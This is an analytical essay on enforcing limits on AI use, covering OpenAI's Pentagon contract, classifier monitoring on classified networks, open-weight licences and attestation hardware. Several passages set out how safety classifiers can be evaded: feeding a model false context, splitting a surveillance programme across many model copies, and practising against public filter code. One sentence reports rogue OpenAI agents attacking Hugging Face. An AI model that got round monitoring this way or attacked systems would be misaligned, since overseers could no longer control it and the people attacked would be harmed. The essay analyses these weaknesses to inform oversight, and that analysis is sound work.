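*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) quotes an earlier memo in which Altman proposed to exclude uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. But surveillance is well suited to the cloud, since anyone searching millions of phone records would do it in a data centre. OpenAI seems to concede this in its published answers, which list cloud-only deployment among the reasons the Pentagon can't use OpenAI's models to power autonomous weapons, but not among the reasons it can't use them for mass surveillance.

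The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI described them. Ha reports in *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon* that Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". On March 4 Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had allowed three months to settle open questions, including the technical mechanisms.

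### Who would receive a warning

A classifier can score a request on a classified network as easily as anywhere else, but getting the score to someone who can act on it is harder. If the request is secret, a record of why the classifier flagged it probably is too, so most of OpenAI's staff couldn't read it. OpenAI hasn't said whether the warning would go to its cleared employees, the Pentagon, or both.

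The number of reviewers is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If the classified service handled 30 million in 150 days, it would average 200,000 a day. If its classifiers flagged 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured in its trial on commercial traffic, there would be 100 flags a day, which one person could read in a little over eight hours at five minutes each.

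But that person would need permission to read them. A security clearance doesn't give someone access to every secret programme, because the Pentagon also decides who needs to know about each one. A national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's people meaningfully informed about sensitive work.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes a February 27 amendment to the contract that allows OpenAI's engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer there could learn things that no classifier would detect, such as how long officers spend on each target. But the clause assigns these engineers to help government employees install and use the system. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might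 give someone at OpenAI the job of inspecting use, but the government redacted all of it.

An engineer who discovered a breach would then have to report it. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* points out that exposing a classified programme could damage the engineer's career and create legal liability. Telling a cleared superior at OpenAI should be much safer, if the contract allows it. OpenAI could then complain to the Pentagon, though it probably couldn't explain the complaint to the public.

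### Can a model in a data centre direct a weapon?

OpenAI's argument about weapons has a sound technical basis. A drone that must recognise and follow a moving target can't wait long for instructions, and an enemy may jam its radio. If a distant model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. The largest models also need far more computing power than a drone can carry. For such reasons, Understanding AI considered the practical stakes of the weapons clause modest in the short term.

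But a weapon can divide the work between two models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones, like those flown in Ukraine, that use a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer for split-second decisions while other software runs in the cloud. A large model in a data centre could choose the target, and the small one could guide the final approach. No OpenAI model would be on the drone, and no person would have to be involved. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point by comparing the large model to a human pilot, who can also steer a drone from far away.

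Anthropic had considered a cloud-only compromise before OpenAI accepted one. According to Hvylya's *A Gradient, Not a Wall*, which relays reporting by The Atlantic, Claude would have synthesised intelligence before operations but made no decisions to kill. Anthropic called the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". It rejected the proposal because networks now connect drones in the field to data centres, and because the military will want to keep its weapons connected to the strongest models for as long as possible.

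Other military uses already take place near the middle of that gradient. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a defence official describes how staff might give a chatbot a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking aircraft locations into account. The official would not say whether the military does this now. People would still make the decisions, but the ranking does not require a model at the edge.

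OpenAI's models are also part of a Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The models translate a commander's words into digital instructions, a use OpenAI considers consistent with its policies. It is unclear whether this counts as "directing" an autonomous weapon, and Shoker argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that OpenAI needs to clarify the word.

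Cloud-only deployment still helps because it keeps OpenAI's weights off drones that could be captured and sends every request through servers where a classifier can score it. Bloomberg Government adds that a system in the cloud is easier to cut off if something goes wrong. The architecture therefore gives somebody a chance to notice and stop an autonomous attack that depends on OpenAI's model, but contrary to OpenAI's claim, it doesn't make such an attack impossible.

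### What a classifier can't tell from the text

Dario Amodei attacked the agreement in a memo to Anthropic's staff that The Information published on March 4. He wrote that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports his technical reasons. A model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans, or whether someone bought that data "in sketchier ways". A user can often defeat its refusals by giving it false information about the data.

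Amodei was attacking a competitor on one of the worst days in his company's history, and he apologised a day after the memo was published. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the memo did not contain his "careful or considered views". His percentages were clearly a guess. The technical reasons are better founded, because they concern evidence outside the text. According to Transformer, a source familiar with the negotiations made a similar point to The Verge, saying that a classifier couldn't confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack.

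Some breaches would leave more evidence. If an analyst uploads location records and most of the coordinates are in Ohio, a classifier can reasonably infer that many of the phones belong to Americans, even if the analyst says otherwise. Coordinates in Frankfurt would be weaker evidence of nationality, since the phones could belong to Germans or to American tourists. A request to give each citizen on a list a loyalty score is easy to recognise, so the ban on "social credit" may be the easiest of the three limits to monitor.

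The Pentagon could also divide a surveillance programme among thousands of copies of the model. Understanding AI notes that each copy might have too little context to recognise the programme. For example, one copy could summarise one person's travel while another compared two addresses, and both tasks would look like routine analysis. A safety stack that stored and linked the requests might detect the pattern, as it might detect a distillation campaign. OpenAI hasn't said whether its stack on the classified networks stores anything.

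### The announced limits and the published contract

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of the contract. They begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow are narrower than the ones OpenAI announced.

| Announced limit | Published wording | What the wording seems to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Autonomous weapons for which those rules require no human control |
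| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions for which the rules require no approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance | Incidental collection, and analysis that the government doesn't call surveillance |

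The main policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, permits them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A weapon can therefore comply with the directive and the contract while doing what most people would think OpenAI's announcement forbids.

The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes won't loosen the limits. According to *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a member of the public asked Altman which provision fixes the limits this way. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, has said the company intended the contract to refer to the law at the time of signing. Astral Codex Ten and the lawyer it consulted consider this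 a highly unusual reading.

The published text supports OpenAI only in part. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The missing date could matter soon, because in May Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with both companies, told a Senate hearing that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

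### The March addition on surveillance

The first version of the contract protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that this left out location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers. US law allows the government to buy such data, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explains in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant. Mulligan had wrongly told a member of the public that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale.

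After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new language, which OpenAI published on March 2. Under that language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" and explicitly covers data bought from companies.

This closed one gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave another. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could say it had not meant to track any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching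 data it already holds. On that reading, an analyst could use OpenAI's model to profile Americans from an existing database without breaching a ban on surveillance.

The March wording also makes the classifier's task harder. A ban on analysing Americans' location records would require OpenAI to work out whose records they are, but the March wording also requires it to work out what the analyst intended.

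OpenAI says the Pentagon has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. Architecture is well suited to enforcing this rule, because whoever manages the accounts can refuse to give the NSA any. But it can't stop the NSA from asking another part of the military to run a task for it, which is one of Laperruque's concerns.

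Others doubt that the exclusion binds the Pentagon. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* quotes Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who doesn't believe the exclusion is in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Publishing the clause would settle the question, but Mulligan told one critic that she was not "obligated to share contract language".

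### Whether OpenAI may block a lawful request

If a classifier recognises that an analyst is building profiles of Americans from purchased data, but the Pentagon's lawyers have approved the project, two provisions could conflict. One lets OpenAI run its safety stack, and the other permits all lawful purposes. Tillipman (2026) asks in *Military AI Policy by Contract* which would prevail, and the published paragraphs don't specify.

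OpenAI replies that it has "full control over the safety stack". Altman's assurance about refusals is consistent with that claim, as is Boaz Barak's suggestion, cited by Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI may use technical safeguards to block some lawful uses. But The Verge's source said OpenAI's classifiers couldn't block anything the government had determined to be legal. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

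Altman's later remarks to his staff make the company's control sound fairly weak. He told them they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

The answer to Tillipman's question affects enforcement more than any improvement to the classifiers would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's stack receives every request, recognises 30% of those that cross the surveillance limit and, where OpenAI is free to block them, stops 95% of those in time:

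1 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

Now suppose OpenAI may block a request only if the Pentagon agrees that it is unlawful, and the Pentagon agrees in one case out of ten:

1 × 0.3 × 0.095 = 0.0285

The same software on the same computers stops fewer than 3% of breaches instead of more than 28%. The contract determines what OpenAI's architecture may do, although OpenAI presents the architecture as protection beyond the contract.

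If OpenAI can't block a use, it can still object. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. Tillipman argues that ending the contract is a poor remedy, because the government has already broken the terms by the time the supplier withdraws. She cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

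A legal dispute might not be quicker. Under most federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees with the government has to keep working and seek money afterwards. OpenAI's agreement developed from a prototype deal of July 2025, one of four the Pentagon made with AI companies that month. Anthropic's deal was an "other transaction", a type of agreement outside the usual procurement rules. If OpenAI's is the same type, its rights in a dispute depend on the terms it negotiated.

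The Pentagon signed the agreement just after rejecting similar limits from Anthropic as an attempt to gain a veto. Tillipman attributes this to OpenAI's terms, which leave the government to interpret the law and remove the risk that a supplier disables the system during an operation. If that is right, the terms that made the agreement acceptable also weaken its enforcement. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gives OpenAI another reason for caution, since a supplier that blocks lawful uses may risk exclusion as Anthropic did.

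### A clause on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents that it had obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. One of them, P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 deal. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

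OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, who called the document an earlier draft. He said OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract.

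The government gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

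The documents show that the Pentagon wanted such a clause but don't establish that OpenAI accepted it. The classified deployment agreement of February 27 would settle the question. It has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the clause, but the government redacted all of the text under that heading.

Even if the clause had survived, it wouldn't prove that the Pentagon received a model without safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean a model that no longer refuses legitimate requests like the CDC prompts that Claude turned down. OpenAI says it isn't giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off".

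Some loosening of the model's refusals seems unavoidable, however. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it for help in prioritising drone strikes, but a model used to rank targets would have to answer such requests. The more a developer relaxes a model's refusals, the more it depends on classifiers outside the model, and therefore on its right to use them.

### What OpenAI and the Pentagon have not disclosed

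Anyone assessing the agreement would need answers to these questions:

- Who operates the data centres, and could OpenAI cut off access by itself?
- Do the classifiers only report requests, or may they block them? If they may block, does that include requests the Pentagon considers lawful?
- Which OpenAI employees can read flagged requests, and from which programmes?
- Does anyone store requests, and for how long?
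- Must the Pentagon approve each update to the classifiers, as it approves each new version of Claude Gov?
- What does the redacted section on oversight require?

Secrecy can justify withholding some details, such as which programmes use the models. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rule on whether a classifier may block a lawful request, since OpenAI has already said publicly that it controls the safety stack. Evans repeated in September that the signed agreement contains all three limits, but that doesn't show how OpenAI can enforce them.

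### The May 2026 agreements with eight companies

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it aimed to avoid depending on a single supplier.

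That is a sensible aim for any large buyer, but it weakens each company's ability to insist on its own rules. Suppose four companies supply suitable models and each would block a particular use with a probability of 90%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four block it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves the Pentagon about a one in three chance of finding a supplier that allows it. If one of the four has decided in advance to allow everything lawful, the other three can't prevent a lawful use, however good their classifiers are.

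More is known about Google's terms than about most of the others', but only from press reports. Fudan University cites The Information and Reuters, which reported that a classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but it gives Google no power to veto lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson called providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms a "responsible approach" to supporting national security.

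Google's stated limits are therefore much like OpenAI's, but Google has not publicly claimed that architecture will enforce them. The Intercept found no section on system oversight in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their agreements differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified agreements.

The government may also write its preference into civilian contracts. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a clause that would forbid an AI system to refuse work because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". If officials adopted the clause as drafted, a civilian agency could treat a classifier that blocks lawful requests as a breach of contract by the developer.

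Suppliers still have some leverage, because replacing a model takes time. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites press reports that the military relies more on OpenAI than before but is still struggling to remove Claude from important systems. A company could cause serious disruption by withdrawing a model that is so deeply embedded, but this would affect every unit that used it, including those that had followed the rules.

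## Models that run from downloaded weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers in a day, then brought it back in July with a new classifier. Moonshot could not switch off downloaded copies of Kimi K3, whose weights it published that July, or add a classifier to them. As the newsletter Interconnected points out, anyone with enough computing power can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot.

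### What a developer gives up

When people run a model on their own machines, the developer receives no requests, account details or billing records, so P(seen) in the earlier formula is 0 unless a user publishes the results or somebody complains.

A developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites Chinese government figures showing more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. One company's software may download the same file thousands of times, so this isn't a count of users, but nobody could trace or delete that many copies.

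People who run a model from downloaded weights can choose whether to update it. Suppose a developer learns that its published model gives useful instructions for making a poison, and releases a new version that refuses. A hospital will probably install the new version, but a poisoner will keep the old one. If the developer had hosted the model on its own service, it could have moved both of them to the new version the same day.

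### Public release and private delivery

Some developers give their weights to specific customers without publishing them. In 2024, Klyman classified the German developer Aleph Alpha as closed, although it supplied weights to customers on their own premises. Anthropic's delivery of Claude Gov to the Pentagon is similar.

A developer that delivers weights privately still sees no requests unless the customer agrees to report them. But it knows who has the weights, and the customer has signed a contract and usually pays. The contract can let the developer inspect the customer's logs and require the customer to install updates and, when the contract ends, delete the weights. If the customer refuses, the developer can stop providing support, withhold the next version or sue. The contract can also require the customer to keep the weights secret. If the customer leaks them, the developer may have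 a trade-secret claim, which it would not have if it had published the weights itself.

An assessor who hears that a customer "has the weights" should therefore ask how the customer got them, because this matters more than whether the computers are in the customer's building.

### What Klyman's survey found in 2024

Klyman's comparison of 30 usage policies dates from April 2024, when Llama 2 was still Meta's main model. The 12 developers that published their main models' weights prohibited more uses on average (24.5) than the 18 that did not (20). Meta and Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each prohibited 44 uses, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates prohibited six.

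The longest lists came from developers that kept their weights private, led by Anthropic with 69 prohibitions. Yet developers with less control over their models prohibited more on average, which seems odd. Klyman suggests that many of them reused standard licences with long lists of restrictions, and that adding a prohibition has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individual users. The averages also leave out developers with no policy for a model, such as xAI, which released Grok-1 under an ordinary open-source licence.

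Klyman found several barriers to enforcement. Developers had few ways to monitor use on other people's machines, and it was unclear whether copyright protected the weights. Klyman also cites an argument that someone who passes a model on has no duty to enforce its rules against the next user, and that the developer can't sue that user.

A model's usage rules are often lost when developers build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a more permissive licence. Many users of these applications may never have seen a rule about use, though the figure doesn't measure how many broke one.

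### The licences of leading models in 2026

Some open-weight models now come with no rules on use, so an assessor should first check whether there are any to enforce. Vercel, a cloud company that offers access to many models, sorts licences by what triggers an extra obligation. The table adds the terms for Kimi K3, which Willison (2026) quotes, and for Qwen 3.8-Max, from RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026).

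| Model | Developer | Type of licence | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google | Standard open-source | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | Standard open-source | None |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Standard open-source | A separate usage policy |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Custom | A usage policy, and Meta's permission for the largest companies |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, smaller version | Alibaba | Standard open-source | None |
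| Qwen 3.8-Max, full version | Alibaba | Custom | Limits on commercial use |
| Devstral 2 | Mistral | Modified open-source | A commercial licence above $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Custom | A separate agreement for companies that sell access to the model and have over $20 million in yearly revenue |

The terms can change between versions. Google attached a Prohibited Use Policy to Gemma 2, according to the licence notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper reporting experiments on several open models. A use that Google prohibited with Gemma 2 may be restricted only by law with Gemma 4.

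OpenAI's arrangement for gpt-oss is harder to interpret. By definition, an open-source licence can't prohibit use in particular fields, and it isn't clear that a separate usage policy can withdraw a permission the licence gives.

Meta's terms are the most restrictive in the table. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a second licence, which Meta may refuse, according to veda.ng (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* also reports a clause that bans use of Llama 4 within the EU.

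Several of the other custom conditions concern money rather than misuse, but Moonshot's could still help with enforcement. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Those platforms must sign an agreement with Moonshot, which could use it to require monitoring. The clause Willison quotes doesn't show whether Moonshot does so.

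The law firm Cooley reports that developers increasingly write custom licences, some with acceptable-use rules. Vercel finds that standard open-source licences cover most of the open-weight traffic it handles. Together, these findings suggest that such rules are common in licences but apply to a minority of actual use.

### Whether a court would enforce the licence

Henderson and Lemley argue that even a clearly worded licence on published weights may be unenforceable in the United States. Their argument starts with how copyright makes software licences enforceable. Copying a program without permission infringes copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to its permission. Anyone who breaks those conditions loses permission and becomes an infringer. A federal appeals court enforced an open-source software licence on this basis in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Because copyright binds everyone,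 the owner can also sue infringers it has never dealt with.

Copyright may not cover weights, however. US law requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model, much as an image generator sets the pixels in a picture. Copyright also excludes purely functional things such as procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

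Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a string of numbers that few people can read. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The creative choices developers make when they select training data are also a weak basis for copyright in the weights, because developers mostly gather that data automatically and don't own it, and US law has no separate right in databases. Nor does the expense of training make the weights copyrightable, because copyright protects originality rather than effort.

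The software that runs the model probably does have copyright protection, but this gives the developer little control because users can run the same weights with other software.

A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta and Stability AI make people accept terms before downloading from their official pages, which a US court would probably treat as a binding agreement. Other people then upload the model elsewhere, often with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies has made no agreement with the developer.

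Federal law may also override a contract that does exist. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and contract claims arise under state law. Courts disagree about which contract claims the Act displaces. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying, which only copyright law can do. A developer without copyright in its weights could face the same objection.

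Copyright law is less likely to override rules about harmful use than rules about copying or competition. A ban on impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy, which is outside the purpose of copyright. Promises to pay also usually remain enforceable. A California judge who rejected a claim by the social network X in 2024 distinguished terms imposed on millions of users from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". That distinction favours developers that deliver weights privately to a paying customer.

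Even a developer that won its case would have to prove its losses, which is difficult if it gave the model away. Laws against hacking are unlikely to help, because the developer gave the user the whole file and the user isn't breaking into anything.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that the argument has limits. They think some narrow, specific rules could be enforceable against a user who clicked "accept", especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Their analysis also concerns US law, though they cite scholars who doubt that copyright covers weights in Canada or the EU. The point about strangers to the contract seems to me the hardest to answer, since it applies even if a court enforces the whole contract.

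No court appears to have settled the matter. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over harmful use, and news coverage since then shows no sign of such a suit. This is weak evidence because a small case could go unreported or settle privately. But in September 2026 RedMonk still described copyright in weights as unsettled law.

Developers also have a reason not to sue. Many of them train on material copied from websites whose terms forbid copying. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its licence strictly, those websites could use the precedent against AI developers, and if it lost, the ruling would show publicly that its licence was unenforceable.

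### Stable Diffusion and the websites San Francisco sued

People have used modified versions of openly available image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which would plainly cover this. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used open models to make such images. Henderson and Lemley point out that no developer had sued them.

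The main obstacle here was stopping the misuse once it was found. The websites were open to the public, so a developer could have found the breach with a search engine, even without requests or logs. The developer could terminate the licence, but the websites would still have the model. It could sue for breach of contract if it could show that the owners had accepted its terms instead of downloading a copy from somewhere else. It could also ask the platforms that host modified models to remove them, but other copies would remain.

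Meta had already tried to remove unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown requests to websites including the code-sharing site GitHub. It eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. The requests relied on the copyright that Henderson and Lemley doubt exists, and even a successful request removes only a public copy, not the copies people have already saved.

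The City Attorney didn't need the licence because he sued under California's law on unfair business practices, which applies whatever model a website uses and whether or not its owner clicked "accept". Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should prohibit harmful uses directly, because developers may enforce their terms only when it suits them commercially. But a public lawsuit comes after the harm, and the developer's best opportunity to prevent that harm is before release. Stability AI has said that it removes unsafe material from its training data for that reason.

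### Open weights on a commercial cloud

Retraining can remove the refusals built into a model, but Ansari notes in his study of monitoring methods that it doesn't affect controls that another company runs outside the model. Whether a user still faces such controls therefore depends partly on whose computers they use.

| Where the weights run | What an outside company can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
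| A cloud company's model service | Requests, answers and account details | Block requests or close the account |
| Machines rented from a cloud company | Identity, payments, machine hours and traffic volume | Close the account |
| The user's own machines | Nothing | Nothing |

A cloud company that hosts a model can control its use in nearly the same ways whether the model is open or closed. AWS, for example, runs Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock and can use classifiers to screen their inputs and outputs. But the cloud company may enforce only its own rules, particularly if the model's licence has no usage rules. Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that cloud companies enforced other developers' policies, although AWS and Google now say they do so for some models.

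A customer that rents whole machines and loads the weights itself leaves much less evidence. The cloud company has only the kind of records that Microsoft used to investigate Unit 8200, and those records can't show whether the customer is using the model to translate novels or plan cyberattacks.

The strongest open models are currently so large that many users turn to these companies. K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would require 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. RedMonk considers it very unlikely that people will run it locally. But many American open models are small enough for a company to run on its own hardware.

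A cloud company can exclude a customer only from its own machines. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If one of them bans a customer, that customer can try the other six, or rent machines and load the weights itself.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Privacy is the simplest reason to run a model from downloaded weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a developer that will store them for 30 days, or trust a promise to delete them. A court also can't order the developer to hand over conversations it never received.

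Users also become less dependent on one company. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no such option. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without any signal, which a remote service could not do.

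Safeguards run by an outside company can also block legitimate users. RedMonk reports that when rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help with its defence. They refused, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. A verification programme might have prevented this, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

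Published weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, tests methods of detecting truth inside models, using weights from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Henderson and Lemley warn that licences can discourage such work. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users to circumvent its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research, so they may deter a careful university without stopping a criminal.

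Despite these benefits, open models make other developers' rules less effective. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones. If Anthropic refuses a dangerous request today, the user may be able to get similar help from an open model a few months later. The estimate comes from general tests, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

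Governments can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In July the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Mozilla says the government declined to impose a ban. A ban would probably have changed which models large American companies used, but it wouldn't have removed the copies people already had.

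Large companies are also the users most likely to follow a licence that nobody can monitor. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises companies to examine the licence before anything else, including copyright and regulation. Even a company that expects to win a lawsuit may prefer to avoid one. Meta's Llama licences add to the risk because they require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use. An assessor can test whether a company takes its obligations seriously by asking for the licence that came with its copy of the model and the name of the person who checked the company's use against it.

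## Changing the architecture so that a rule can be enforced

A developer can't recall weights it has already handed over, but it can deliver its next model differently. Suppose a police agency wants a model to help with investigations, and the contract forbids the agency from tracking residents without a warrant. The agency wants to run the model on an isolated network because its files name suspects and informants. If the developer simply supplies the weights, it will probably never learn whether officers follow the rule.

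Several changes could improve the developer's position. The table shows which factor of the earlier formula each one mainly raises.

| Change | Factor raised | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside encrypted hardware | P(seen) | Some speed, and trust in the chip maker | Hardware on sale, but not yet part of the large model services |
| Summary reports without content | P(seen), in part | Totals reveal patterns of work | Similar alerts exist on connected services |
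| Independent auditor on the isolated network | P(seen) and P(recognised) | Salaries, clearances and one more person with access | Routine in other fields, new for usage policies |
| Required fields, such as a case number | P(recognised) | Extra work and false entries | Buildable with current tools |
| Licences that expire unless renewed | P(stopped in time) | A late renewal stops lawful work | Common for ordinary software, but hard to make tamper-proof |
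| Withholding some capabilities | None; some breaches become impossible | Lawful users lose them too | In use |

### Hardware that proves which software it runs

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the program and its data are encrypted so that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter them. When a program loads there, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. In a check called attestation, anyone who receives the signed hash can compare it with the hash of the program they expected. If the agency had changed one line of the developer's classifier, the hashes would not match.

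In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. They ran the agent and the filter in a protected area on an Amazon machine, which issued a signed statement covering the filter's code, the question and the answer. To test the check, they altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100. The check detected every alteration.

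A developer could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to hardware that proves it is running the approved classifier. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes similar encryption as a protection against theft of the weights. On the police network, encryption would also stop the agency from running the model without the classifier or training out its refusals, unless someone broke the hardware's protection. Without encrypted weights, attestation would show that a monitored copy existed but not that the agency had no unmonitored copy.

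Proof that a filter ran doesn't show that it worked. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Their method also requires the filter's code to be public so that users can check the hash, which lets a dishonest operator practise getting past it. The police agency's developer could keep its classifier secret, because the developer has its own copy to check the hash against. But the agency might refuse to let a program it can't inspect read its case files.

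*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the protection is also weaker where someone has physical access to the machine than in a guarded data centre. On an isolated network, the people with that access usually work for the customer.

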